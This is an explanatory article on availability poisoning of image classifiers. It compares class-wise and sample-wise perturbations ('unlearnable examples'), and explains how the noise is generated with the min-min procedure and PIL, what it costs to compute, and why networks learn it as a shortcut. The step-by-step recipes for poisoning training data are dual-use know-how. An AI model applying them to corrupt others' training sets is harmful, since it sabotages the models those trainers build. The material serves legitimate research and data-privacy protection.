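# Class-wise and sample-wise perturbations in availability poisoning

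## What are class-wise and sample-wise perturbations?

An image classifier learns to identify what a picture shows by training on a large set of labeled pictures. Most current classifiers are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the network's answers match the labels. In availability poisoning, someone spoils the training set by adding small changes to the images, usually too faint for a person to notice, while leaving every label correct. A network trained on the altered images then does badly on ordinary ones.

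The change to an image is usually called a "perturbation" or "noise", though most methods compute it carefully and little of it is random. A class-wise perturbation is one pattern added to every image with a given label, so all the birds get one pattern and all the ships another. A sample-wise perturbation is a pattern made for a single image.

*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a paper on making such noise with little computation, traces the idea to 2012, when Biggio and colleagues seriously disrupted a support vector machine, a simple classifier, with a single carefully chosen example. Deep networks were harder to disrupt, and *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) credits a group led by Feng with the first success. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) then compared the class-wise and sample-wise forms and gave the altered images their most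 common name, "unlearnable examples". The technique is also called a "generalization attack", "delusive attack" or "availability attack". *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explains that the last name refers to making the data unavailable to machine learning, although people can still view the images.

### The data owner and the trainer

The data owner adds the noise to the original images before releasing them. The trainer collects the released images and their labels and trains a network on them, possibly after trying to remove the noise.

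Huang and colleagues assume that the data owner can alter their own images freely, but cannot interfere with training or see the rest of the training set, and can add the noise only once. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) also assumes that the owner does not know the trainer's network design, starting weights or training routine. The owner therefore computes the noise on a stand-in network, called the surrogate model, and hopes that it also works on the trainer's network. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 works, assumes that the trainer fully controls the network and the training procedure, including data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the images).

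Who owns the data affects the choice between class-wise and sample-wise perturbations. The owner can be one person with a few selfies, as in the face-recognition study by Huang and colleagues, or a social media company that alters every picture its users upload, as Fowl and colleagues have in mind. A company can put one pattern on all the bird photographs on its site. Separate users who each protect a handful of bird photographs would have to agree on a pattern, or the class would end up with several. Face recognition avoids this problem because each person is a class, and one user's pattern covers all of it.

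Once a poisoned image is public, its owner cannot add better noise to the copies a trainer has already saved. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that the trainer can therefore wait for a better model. Their example is Fawkes, a tool with which people alter photographs of their faces before posting them. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and its noise failed against MagFace, a face-recognition model from March 2021. Fawkes users could put stronger noise on new photographs, but a trainer could ignore those and keep using the old ones, since a face changes slowly. The argument is probably weaker for pictures that lose their value within months, because the noise has to work for less time.

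Authors disagree about which party is the attacker. For Tao and colleagues, the attacker is whoever adds the noise, and the defender is the trainer, a company that has scraped data from people it cannot trust. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues keep those labels even though the trainer in their setting is invading someone's privacy, which they note is odd. Huang and colleagues reverse the labels, as do Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, who call the noise the defence and learning in spite of it the attack. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, also use the reversed labels but concede that the same noise can count as an attack, depending on who uses it and why. "Data owner" and "trainer" refer to the same two parties in all of these works.

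### The two forms in symbols

Let x be an image, written as a list of numbers, and y its label. The training set has n images in K classes, and x' is the version that the owner releases. In the notation of Huang and colleagues:

- sample-wise: x' = x + δ_i, where i is the number of the image, so there are n patterns;
- class-wise: x' = x + δ_y, where y is the label, so there are K patterns.

On CIFAR-10, the dataset in most of these experiments, sample-wise noise takes far more numbers to specify than class-wise noise. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Class-wise noise for the whole set is 10 patterns, or 30,720 numbers, and each pattern appears in 5,000 images. Sample-wise noise is 50,000 patterns, or 153.6 million numbers.

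Some perturbations fall between class-wise and sample-wise. Huang and colleagues gave each class two patterns and picked one at random for each image, and they point out that adding more patterns per class eventually produces sample-wise noise. Either form can be combined with different ways of generating the noise. Huang and colleagues made random noise, error-maximizing noise (which raises a trained surrogate model's loss, its measure of error) and error-minimizing noise (which lowers the loss during training, so that little seems left to learn), each in both forms.

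Whatever the recipe, the owner's goal is the same two-level problem, which Fowl and colleagues and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues write in nearly identical terms:

- choose the patterns δ to maximise the average loss L(f(x; θ(δ)), y) on ordinary test images,
- where θ(δ) are the weights that minimise the sum of L(f(x_i + δ_i; θ), y_i) over the training images.

Here f is the network and θ its weights. In the first line, the data owner chooses noise that will make the trained network perform badly. In the second, the trainer trains the network normally on the poisoned images. Class-wise noise adds one restriction: δ_i and δ_j must be equal whenever images i and j have the same label. In theory, the best sample-wise noise is at least as strong as the best class-wise noise, because every class-wise solution is also a permitted sample-wise one. But solving the problem exactly for a deep network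 is infeasible, because each trial of δ would take a full training run. All practical methods therefore approximate the solution, and an approximation can find stronger noise with the restriction than without it.

### The perturbation budget

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that δ may make to any single value in the image, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Without this limit, the owner could paint over the picture. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the usual budget of 8/255 lets a value move by at most 8 steps either way. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. The same limit applies to class-wise and sample-wise perturbations, and it doesn't restrict how many images may share a pattern.

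Huang and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that people cannot see changes of this size. Their appendix gives 16/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs. Fowl and colleagues describe 4/255, half the usual budget, as "almost imperceptible", which suggests that noise at 8/255 may be visible in some pictures.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues list two methods that limit the Euclidean length of the whole pattern (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) instead of the change to each value. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 1 for autoregressive noise and about 1.3 for the synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues. A pattern that changed every value by 8/255 would have a length of about 1.74. These two methods therefore limit the pattern to a shorter length, but they can concentrate the change on a few pixels. One-pixel Shortcut, a class-wise method, does not limit how much it changes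 its pixel. Accuracy figures for these methods are not strictly comparable with those for noise limited to 8/255.

### Clean test accuracy and the datasets

Researchers measure the strength of an availability poison by clean test accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the trained network labels correctly. Lower accuracy means a stronger poison. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, 1,000 from each class, so random guessing scores 10%. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, scored 94.56% after training on clean images. Random noise at 8/255 lowered this only to 90.52%, so a small change does little harm by itself. Their error-maximizing noise lowered it to 6.25%, which is worse than random guessing and means that the network learned something systematically wrong.

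A network with a low test score may still have learned something about the pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10, froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. With the noise of Fowl and colleagues, test accuracy rose to 69.99%, compared with 35.97% for a network with random weights treated the same way. With class-wise error-minimizing noise it reached 34.09%, no better than random weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the same concern in 2026, that testing a model as it stands doesn't measure how easily someone could recover knowledge it seemed to lack.

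Random guessing depends on the number of classes, so the same score can mean quite different things on different datasets.

| Dataset | What it holds | Classes | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 small training images of animals and vehicles | 10 | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 small training images, 500 per class | 100 | 1% |
| SVHN | small photographs of house-number digits | 10 | 10% |
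| ImageNet | over a million larger photographs | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| ImageNet subset of Huang and colleagues | the first 100 ImageNet classes | 100 | 1% |
| WebFace | photographs of faces, one class per person | 10,575 | about 0.01% |

To save computing, Huang and colleagues used only a fifth of the ImageNet subset's images for the sample-wise test. ResNet-18 scored 60.42% on clean images in that test and 76.52% in the class-wise test, so the two ImageNet results have different baselines. The researchers' face study also uses two other collections. They used 100 people from CelebA to compute the noise, and 6,000 pairs of photographs from LFW to test whether a model can tell if two pictures show the same person.

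### When only part of the data carries noise

*When Priors Backfire* (2026) notes that the standard experiment alters the entire training set, although in practice only part of it may carry noise. Overall test accuracy hardly falls when clean and noisy data are mixed. When Huang and colleagues added noise to 80% of CIFAR-10 and left 20% clean, ResNet-18 reached 86.85% with sample-wise noise and 87.23% with class-wise noise, compared with 84.30% when trained on the clean 20% alone.

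This is a failure if the owner hoped to ruin the trainer's model, but it is nearly a success if they only wanted their own pictures to be of no use, because 40,000 poisoned images added less than three percentage points to the model's accuracy. The noise can also work on a single class. When Huang and colleagues poisoned only the birds, the network misclassified most clean test birds (almost all of them with class-wise noise) but still recognised the other nine classes. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports the same result for a newer kind of noise, with accuracy dropping to nearly 0% on the protected classes and staying largely unaffected on the rest.

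### How a class-wise pattern differs from a backdoor

A class-wise pattern resembles a backdoor trigger, which is also a fixed pattern added to many training images. A backdoor attacker, however, wants a network that works normally until the trigger appears in a test image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish the two attacks by accuracy on clean data, which a backdoor preserves and availability poisoning destroys. Yu and colleagues add that a trigger repeats across images while advanced availability attacks give each image its own noise, but this separates backdoors only from the sample-wise form.

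Huang and colleagues tested whether class-wise noise would work as a backdoor trigger. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of poisoned images, then added the pattern of another, randomly chosen class to clean test images. The attack succeeded if the network predicted that other class. Error-maximizing patterns succeeded more than 75% of the time with only 20% of the training images poisoned, while random and error-minimizing patterns needed at least 80% of the images poisoned to reach that rate. Huang and colleagues conclude that their method is different from a backdoor attack. That is fair as a statement about its purpose and about small shares of poisoned data, but when most of the training set carries the noise, the network associates each pattern with its label strongly enough that the pattern does act as a trigger.

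### Cheap to apply, easier to expose

When Huang and colleagues introduced the two forms, they noted that sample-wise noise has to be generated separately for every image, which they thought might limit its practical use. Class-wise noise is more efficient to generate and more flexible, because an owner who already has the bird pattern can add it to a new bird photograph with no further computing. However, they warned that class-wise noise "may get more easily exposed".

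Yu and colleagues describe how a trainer could remove class-wise noise. Suppose the trainer finds the original of one poisoned bird photograph, perhaps because the owner once posted it elsewhere. Subtracting the original from the poisoned copy leaves the noise pattern. If the noise is class-wise, the trainer can subtract the same pattern from all 5,000 bird images, whereas a sample-wise pattern would work only on that one photograph.

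## How is each kind of noise made, and what does it cost?

Class-wise noise is known for taking little computation to make because of the procedure that Huang and colleagues published in 2021 for making error-minimizing noise. They used it for both class-wise and sample-wise noise with only a few changes, so comparing the two versions shows why sample-wise noise takes more computation.

Instead of the owner's two-level problem, which is infeasible to solve exactly, Huang and colleagues solve an easier one:

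- choose the surrogate's weights θ and the noise δ, both to minimise the average loss L(f'(x + δ; θ), y) over the owner's images,
- while keeping ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f' is the surrogate model. The problem does not include ordinary test images, which are what the owner ultimately cares about. The method affects them indirectly, because once the noise has pushed the loss close to zero, training has hardly anything left to correct. Huang and colleagues call this a "min-min" problem because the weights and the noise both lower the loss. Adversarial training is a "min-max" problem because the noise raises the loss while the weights lower it.

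### The min-min procedure

The procedure starts with an untrained ResNet-18 as the surrogate and repeats four steps:

1. Train the surrogate for M steps on images that carry the current noise. M is 10 for CIFAR-10, 20 for CIFAR-100 and 100 for the ImageNet subset.
2. Hold the weights still and update the noise. The gradient of the loss shows, for every value in an image, whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. Move each value a fixed distance α in the direction that lowers the loss.
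3. Clip the noise, so that no value ends up more than ε away from the original.
4. Measure the surrogate's error, the share of noisy images that it still gets wrong. Stop if the error is below a threshold λ, and otherwise go back to step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 fit in one formula:

x'_{t+1} = Π_ε( x'_t − α · sign(∇_x L(f'(x'_t), y)) )

In this formula, x'_t is the image after t updates, "sign" keeps the direction of the gradient and discards its size, and Π_ε clips the result. Huang and colleagues set α to a tenth of the budget, or 0.8/255. Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 and lowering it would reduce the loss. One update takes it to 119.2, and ten updates in the same direction take it to 112, the lowest value the clipping allows.

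Huang and colleagues say that the surrogate's training steps between noise updates "should be limited", because the weights and the noise are optimized for the same objective. Presumably, a surrogate trained for too long would classify the clean pictures correctly by itself, leaving little error for the noise to remove.

Sample-wise noise can also be made without signed steps. Huang and colleagues used L-BFGS, another optimisation method, and replaced the hard limit on each value with a penalty on the squared length of the noise. This took 200 steps per image, and the noise was slightly less effective.

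### One pattern per image or one per class

In Huang and colleagues' pseudocode, the two forms differ only in how the program looks up the noise for an image. The sample-wise version uses the pattern for that image, δ_i, and the class-wise version uses the pattern for its label, δ_y. The remaining differences are in the settings, which appear side by side in the commands released with the code.

| Setting on CIFAR-10 | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
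|---|---|---|
| Patterns to compute | 50,000 | 10 |
| Images used to compute them | all 50,000 | 20%, or 10,000 |
| Noise updates per image in each round | 20 | 1 |
| Stop when the surrogate's error falls below (λ) | 1% | 10% |

In the sample-wise version, each image gets its own noise pattern, which depends on that image and the surrogate model. The procedure takes 20 steps on each image and stores the result before moving to the next.

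The class-wise version makes one pattern for each class. For birds, it adds the pattern to one bird photograph, updates the pattern with a single step, and carries the result over to the next bird photograph. These changes accumulate over every round until the procedure stops. With 10,000 images spread over ten classes, each pattern goes through about 1,000 images per round. The owner then adds the finished patterns to the whole training set, including the 40,000 images not used to make them.

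Huang and colleagues use one step per image for class-wise noise because "small iterative steps avoid overfitting to the specific example". Twenty steps of 0.8/255 add up to 16/255, the full width of the allowed range from −8/255 to 8/255. With twenty steps per image, a single bird photograph could reverse every value in the pattern, and the final pattern would mostly fit the last photograph processed. With one step, a photograph can shift each value by only a tenth of the 8/255 limit. Later photographs will tend to undo a change that helps only one, while a change that helps most of them builds up until it reaches the limit. This explanation is plausible, but Huang and colleagues don't report a class-wise run with more steps that would test it.

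Error-maximizing noise uses the formula for error-minimizing noise with a plus sign in place of the minus, so each step raises the loss. The surrogate must already classify well, so Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 beforehand. For the sample-wise form, they took 20 steps per image. For the class-wise form, they used a 2017 procedure by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for finding one pattern that fools a network on many images, and again ran it on 20% of the training set. Fowl and colleagues later took 250 steps per image, and their strongest version lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label rather than raising it for the right one.

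### What the computing costs

Huang and colleagues estimate that generating class-wise error-minimizing noise for CIFAR-10 takes roughly 10% of normal training time, and generating sample-wise noise takes roughly 60%.

That sixfold gap is smaller than the settings suggest. One round of sample-wise updates needs a million gradient computations (50,000 images times 20 steps), and one round of class-wise updates needs 10,000. Huang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Probably the class-wise procedure runs for more rounds, and each round also includes some surrogate training and an error check, which don't need a hundred times less computation, as the noise updates do.

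In 2022, Yu and colleagues timed how long it took to generate noise on a server with one Tesla V100 GPU. Error-minimizing noise took about 2,700 seconds on SVHN, about 3,500 on CIFAR-10 and more than 28,000 (nearly eight hours) on an ImageNet subset. The 250-step noise of Fowl and colleagues took slightly longer on all three datasets. For error-minimizing noise, Yu and colleagues describe the sample-wise procedure, with 20 updates for every image, and give no class-wise time. If the ratio of sample-wise to class-wise time that Huang and colleagues reported also held on this server, class-wise noise for CIFAR-10 would take about ten minutes.

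According to Yu and colleagues, the computation needed to make the noise grows as n · T · L(dw + w²), where n is the number of images, T the number of updates, d the number of values in an image, and L and w the depth and width of the surrogate network. The factor L(dw + w²) is the computation for one forward and backward pass through the surrogate. Class-wise noise reduces n and T. A much smaller surrogate reduces L and w, which helps just as much and still lets the owner make a separate pattern for every image.

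### Class patterns drawn at random

The owner can also generate class-wise patterns at random, without a surrogate model or gradients. This requires only the labels, and the owner could make the patterns before collecting any images.

Huang and colleagues drew each value of a class pattern at random between −ε and ε. In their 2023 comparison, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used coarser random noise. They chose each value by something like a coin toss, then scaled the result to fit the budget of 8/255. Each class has its own pattern of 3,072 values, which looks like coloured static.

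Their other class-wise pattern, Regions-4, is even simpler. For each class they toss the coin 12 times, which gives four colours of three values each. Each colour fills one 16-by-16-pixel quarter of a 32-by-32 image. Each bird photograph then has, for example, a faint green tint in its top left quarter and a faint red one in the top right. Twelve tosses allow only 4,096 patterns. With a fair coin, the chance that at least two classes get the same pattern is about 1 in 90 for ten classes but about 70% for 100 classes, so the owner of a larger dataset would need to check for duplicates and redraw.

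The region patterns come from an earlier paper, *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, in which Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) varied the number of patches from one to 1,024. One patch tints the whole picture, while 1,024 patches give every pixel its own colour, which amounts to the random noise above. They chose patches because convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, seem to favour local features. They also tried smooth patterns because these networks seem to favour slow changes across an image. To make a smooth pattern, they drew random strengths for a few slow waves, set all the faster waves to zero and converted the result into an image. All of these patterns are class-wise, and those with four or 16 patches lowered accuracy most reliably.

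### Does a separate pattern for each image have to be expensive?

In 2022, Yu and colleagues gave strong evidence that sample-wise noise can be practical to generate, after Huang and colleagues had objected that it might not be. Their synthetic noise gives every image its own pattern, with the patterns for each class scattered around a common point, and needs neither a surrogate model nor the owner's images. Generating it took under 3 seconds per dataset on a single processor core without a GPU, while error-minimizing noise took between 45 minutes and eight hours for the same datasets.

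Synthetic noise also doesn't require the owner to find extra data. Yu and colleagues point out that error-minimizing noise can require extra pictures, as it did in the face study by Huang and colleagues.

Not all newer methods take less compute. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) uses mutual information (a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another) to explain and design such noise. It reports that its method takes about 3.6 hours on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and about 45 hours on an ImageNet subset, using a single NVIDIA A800 GPU.

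Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, timed eight methods on CIFAR-10, using an NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. Their results and the earlier ones by Yu and colleagues, all in seconds, are:

| Noise | Surrogate | Yu and colleagues, 2022 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | deep network | about 3,500 | 1,650 |
| Error-maximizing (Fowl and colleagues) | trained deep network | about 4,100 | 40,140 |
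| Self-ensemble protection | checkpoints saved during training | | 26,780 |
| Robust error-minimizing | adversarially trained deep network | | 54,460 |
| Autoregressive | none | | 15,230 |
| Perturbation-Induced Linearization | linear classifier | | 40.53 |
| Random filter per class, clipped to 8/255 | none | | 9.11 |
| Synthetic | none | under 3 | 2.50 |

The two sets of timings agree on synthetic noise but differ widely on the noise of Fowl and colleagues, which took almost ten times as long to make in 2026, on a newer GPU. Error-minimizing noise took less than half as long in 2026. Code and settings probably matter more here than hardware, so a two- or threefold difference between methods in such a table means little. But the gap between methods that take seconds and those that take minutes or hours is too wide to explain this way.

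Noise can be slow to make even without a surrogate. Autoregressive noise doesn't use one, yet it took more than four hours to generate, about nine times as long as error-minimizing noise. This is probably because the method computes the values of each pattern one after another from neighbouring values, and repeats this for all 50,000 images.

### Sample-wise noise from a linear classifier

Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL) still uses a surrogate, but the surrogate is a linear classifier instead of a deep network. For CIFAR-10, the classifier has 3,072 by 10 weights, one for each combination of image value and class. It scores each class by multiplying the image values by that class's weights and adding the results, then picks the class with the highest score. Liu and colleagues chose a linear classifier because earlier work, by Yu and colleagues among others, had found that linear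 models can recognise the noise of many existing methods.

Liu and colleagues first train the surrogate, a linear classifier, on the clean images for 30 iterations. They then fix its weights, initialize each image's noise randomly, and update that noise 30 times with signed gradient steps and clipping. Unlike the min-min procedure, the method does not alternate between these two stages, so the surrogate never trains on the noise.

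Each update lowers a weighted sum of two losses:

0.9 · CE(f(δ), y) + 0.1 · KL(f(x − δ), uniform)

CE, the cross-entropy loss, is small when the classifier, given only the noise, predicts the right label with confidence. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is small when the classifier gives all ten classes about equal probability for the altered picture. Liu and colleagues release x − δ instead of the usual x + δ. For a linear classifier, the score of x − δ is the score of x minus the score of δ. Since the classifier labels δ as "bird", subtracting it from a bird photograph removes some of the evidence for "bird" that a linear model would use, and also leaves a mark that other bird photographs share.

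The cross-entropy part provides most of the protection. When Liu and colleagues removed it, a ResNet-18 trained on the resulting images still scored 90.71% on clean test images. With only the cross-entropy part, the score was 13.12%, about as low as with both parts. Leaving out the first stage, so that the linear classifier had random weights, weakened the protection against some forms of data augmentation but did not remove it.

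PIL noise is sample-wise, since every image has its own δ_i and its own 30 updates, but the patterns within a class probably resemble one another. For a linear classifier with weight table W, the gradient of the cross-entropy part with respect to δ is W(p − e_y), where p holds the probabilities the classifier assigns to the noise and e_y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. This gradient does not depend on the photograph x. The patterns for two bird images therefore differ only because of their random starting noise and the lightly weighted KL part, and the rest of the update pushes both towards the same "bird" direction.

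PIL took 40.53 seconds, about 40 times faster than error-minimizing noise on the same machine. If class-wise error-minimizing noise takes a sixth as long to make as the sample-wise form, it would take about 275 seconds there, so PIL makes 50,000 separate patterns in less time than error minimization would need for ten. The objection by Huang and colleagues therefore applies to noise made with a deep surrogate, but no longer to sample-wise noise in general.

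For a company that alters every picture its users upload, the computing time per image matters more than the total for a fixed dataset. At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured, a million new images of CIFAR-10's size would take about nine hours of GPU time with error-minimizing noise and less than 15 minutes with PIL. Larger photographs would take longer. Class-wise noise is faster still, since new images need no further computing. PIL would need 30 updates for each image but no more storage than class-wise noise, because its linear classifier for CIFAR-10 has 30,720 weights, as many numbers as the ten class-wise patterns contain.

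## Why does a network learn the noise instead of the pictures?

Training changes a network's weights in whatever way lowers the loss on the training images. It doesn't distinguish features of a bird from features that merely accompany the label "bird". With class-wise noise, all 5,000 bird images in CIFAR-10 carry the same pattern, and each of the other nine classes has its own. A network that detects the ten patterns can therefore label the whole training set correctly without learning what the pictures show. Ordinary test images don't carry these patterns, so the network does little better than guessing on them.

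Yu and colleagues describe this as shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in ordinary data. Their example is a network that recognised cows by the grass behind them and failed when the grass was gone. Grass is easy to see, but the noise is faint and lies on top of real content that also predicts the label. The perfect match between pattern and label is therefore only part of the explanation. The pattern must also be easier for the network to learn than the bird.

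### How a faint pattern separates two classes

This rough calculation is an illustration, not a result from any of the papers. In it, each CIFAR-10 image is a point with 3,072 coordinates, one per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each class gets a random pattern in which every value is either +8/255 or −8/255.

- Two such patterns disagree on about half of the values, or 1,536, and differ by 16/255 (about 0.063) at each of them.
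- The distance between the patterns is therefore about 0.063 × √1,536, or 2.5.
- If the two classes were in roughly the same place before, the noise moves them 2.5 apart, and each class sits about 1.2 from the midpoint.
- Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, so the images spread about 0.25 along an average direction.

A linear classifier can measure how far an image lies along the line between the two patterns and separate the classes at the midpoint. An image would have to be about five standard deviations from the centre of its class to be misclassified. If the images followed a bell curve, that would happen to about one in two million.

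No single value separates the classes well, because even where the two patterns differ, they shift the classes apart by only a quarter of a standard deviation. The classifier succeeds by adding up 1,536 of these small differences, while the variation between pictures mostly cancels out. This is easier with larger images, since a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, which puts the patterns seven times as far apart without increasing the spread along an average direction.

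A pattern of large tinted patches should be harder for a linear classifier to pick out than a finer pattern, because brightness and colour in photographs also differ mostly over broad areas. Measurements by Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, are consistent with this. Their linear classifiers, trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, labelled 97.15% of the training images correctly when the class patterns had four patches, 99.87% with 16 patches and 100% with 64. The figure for clean images was 46.53%.

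### A theorem about whole images

Class-wise patterns on their own are always easy to separate, since there are only as many of them as there are classes. A trainer, however, has only the pictures with the noise already added. Zhu and colleagues proved when those whole images become linearly separable. Take N images of d values each, between 0 and 1, in C classes, and let every value of every class pattern be +ε or −ε with equal probability. The poisoned images are then linearly separable with probability at least

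1 − NC · (2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32)).

The proof uses a linear classifier whose weights are the class patterns themselves. To score an image for a class, it multiplies each value of the image by the matching value of that class's pattern and adds up the products. Three quantities go into the scores:

1. The correct class pattern multiplied by itself contributes exactly dε² to the correct class's score.
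2. The picture multiplied by any random pattern contributes something that averages zero. The proof limits the probability that this reaches dε²/3 in either direction, which gives the first exponential.
3. The correct pattern multiplied by another class's pattern also averages zero. The second exponential limits the probability that this reaches dε²/4.

If neither limit is exceeded, the correct class scores more than 2/3 of dε² and every other class scores less than 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12 of it, so the classifier picks the correct class. The factor NC appears because this must hold for every image and every class.

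The theorem guarantees nothing for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget. With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, dε² is only about 3, and the formula gives a lower bound of roughly −845,000 on a probability, which can never be negative anyway. For a dataset of this size, the theorem would need a budget of about 73/255 to guarantee anything, or images of about 290 by 290 pixels at 8/255. The guarantee does hold for larger images with more noise. For 130,000 images of 224 by 224 pixels in 100 classes, at the 16/255 that Huang and colleagues used for ImageNet, the formula gives a failure probability below one in a million.

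The formula in the proof assumes the worst possible images, so the classifier does much better on real ones than the formula suggests. Zhu and colleagues tested the proof's classifier, which uses the class patterns as its weights, on CIFAR-10 with random patterns at 8/255. It labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned images correctly, and a trained linear classifier reached 100%.

### Does sample-wise noise also predict the label?

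The effect disappears if every image gets its own random pattern, because a pattern that occurs on only one image carries no information about any other image. Both Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues found that networks trained on such images still learned well.

Sample-wise error-minimizing noise differs from image to image, yet it still ruins training. In 2021, Huang and colleagues wrote that "there is no explicit correlation between the noise and the label" in this case. They attributed the damage only to the low loss on each image, which gives the image little influence on the weights. If so, class-wise and sample-wise noise would work for different reasons.

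Yu and colleagues trained linear models to predict each image's label from its sample-wise noise alone. The models reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimizing noise, on DeepConfuse, in which a second network generates the noise, and on NTGA, which computes the noise from a mathematical approximation of very wide networks. On the error-maximizing noise of Fowl and colleagues, they reached 100% for the version that aims at a chosen wrong label and 91.5% for the version that only raises the loss for the right one. A linear model trained on clean pictures reached 49.9% training accuracy.

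The linear model probably did not memorise the patterns. When points are assigned at random to two classes, a linear rule can usually separate them only if there are at most about twice as many points as dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is about 6,000 points, far fewer than the 50,000 patterns, so the patterns within a class must have something in common.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the surrogate's design caused the result. Their surrogates used ReLU, a function applied between layers that makes the network piecewise linear, and this might have made the noise easy for a linear model to separate. They replaced ReLU with Tanh, a smooth function, and generated the error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise again. Linear models still reached between 92.7% and 100% accuracy on the new noise.

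In 2023, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the linear test on the noise alone with more methods, while Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear model and a small two-layer network to whole poisoned images. The table gives training accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The first row shows the results for all three models fitted to clean pictures.

| Noise | Form | Linear model, noise alone | Linear model, whole images | Two-layer network, whole images |
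|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | | 53.88 | 46.53 | 57.33 |
| Random | class-wise | 100 | 100 | 99.13 |
| Four patches | class-wise | 100 | 97.15 | 99.82 |
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 100 | 100 | 99.66 |
| Error-minimizing | sample-wise | 100 | 99.99 | 99.77 |
| NTGA | sample-wise | 100 | 97.39 | 99.13 |
| Robust error-minimizing | sample-wise | 100 | 78.49 | 99.41 |
| Autoregressive | sample-wise | 39.58 | 46.96 | 96.75 |

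Class-wise and sample-wise error-minimizing noise give nearly identical results in this table. Much less noise is also enough. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a linear model correctly labeled 93.15% of the poisoned images with sample-wise error-minimizing noise at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, and 99.87% at 4/255.

### Why patterns made separately end up alike

The noise patterns in a class resemble one another because they all come from the same surrogate. In the min-min procedure, each noise update changes a bird photograph in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss for the label "bird". That direction depends partly on the photograph and partly on the surrogate's weights, which are the same for every bird. The surrogate then trains on the noisy images. Whatever the bird patterns have in common now predicts "bird", so the surrogate gives it more weight, and the next round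 of noise updates adds more of it. Huang and colleagues do not describe this feedback, but it probably follows from their procedure alternating between training the weights and updating the noise.

The linear surrogate in Perturbation-Induced Linearization probably produces an even stronger resemblance. The low accuracy that Liu and colleagues achieved with this noise further supports the shortcut explanation.

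Making error-maximizing noise involves no feedback, because the surrogate's weights stay fixed. If the owner picks one wrong label for a whole class, such as "frog" for every bird, each pattern adds features that the surrogate associates with frogs. If the noise only has to raise the loss, one bird may move towards "frog" and another towards "airplane". This may be why the linear model fitted all of the first kind of noise but only 91.5% of the second.

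Zhu and colleagues measured the resemblance between patterns by cosine similarity, which is 1 for patterns that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Sample-wise error-minimizing patterns had an average similarity of 0.1232 within a class and 0.0024 between classes. The figures were 0.7757 and 0.2317 for NTGA, and 0.0253 and 0.0036 for error-maximizing noise. Random patterns averaged about zero both within and between classes.

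Another rough calculation suggests that even a similarity of 0.12 is more than enough to make the classes linearly separable. Suppose each pattern consists of a part that the whole class shares and a part of its own, which scatters evenly over the 3,072 dimensions. A similarity of 0.1232 then means that the shared part has about 35% of the pattern's length. The shared parts of two classes each lie about 25% of a pattern's length from their midpoint, while the individual parts have a standard deviation of only about 1.7% of that length in any one direction. The noise of each class would therefore be centered about 15 standard deviations from the dividing line. Real patterns don't scatter so evenly, but they could be much less even and still be linearly separable.

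Huang and colleagues added random noise to a class-wise error-minimizing pattern. Test accuracy was 14.94%, compared with 16.42% for the class-wise pattern alone, so the extra variation did not weaken the poison.

### Autoregressive noise, which a linear model cannot sort

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found in 2023 that one method, autoregressive noise, does not fit the linear explanation. It uses a different rule for each class to compute every value of a pattern from its neighbours. A linear model labelled only 39.58% of these patterns correctly, compared with 53.88% of clean pictures. The noise still worked, as a ResNet-18 trained on images that carried it scored 13.77% on clean test images.

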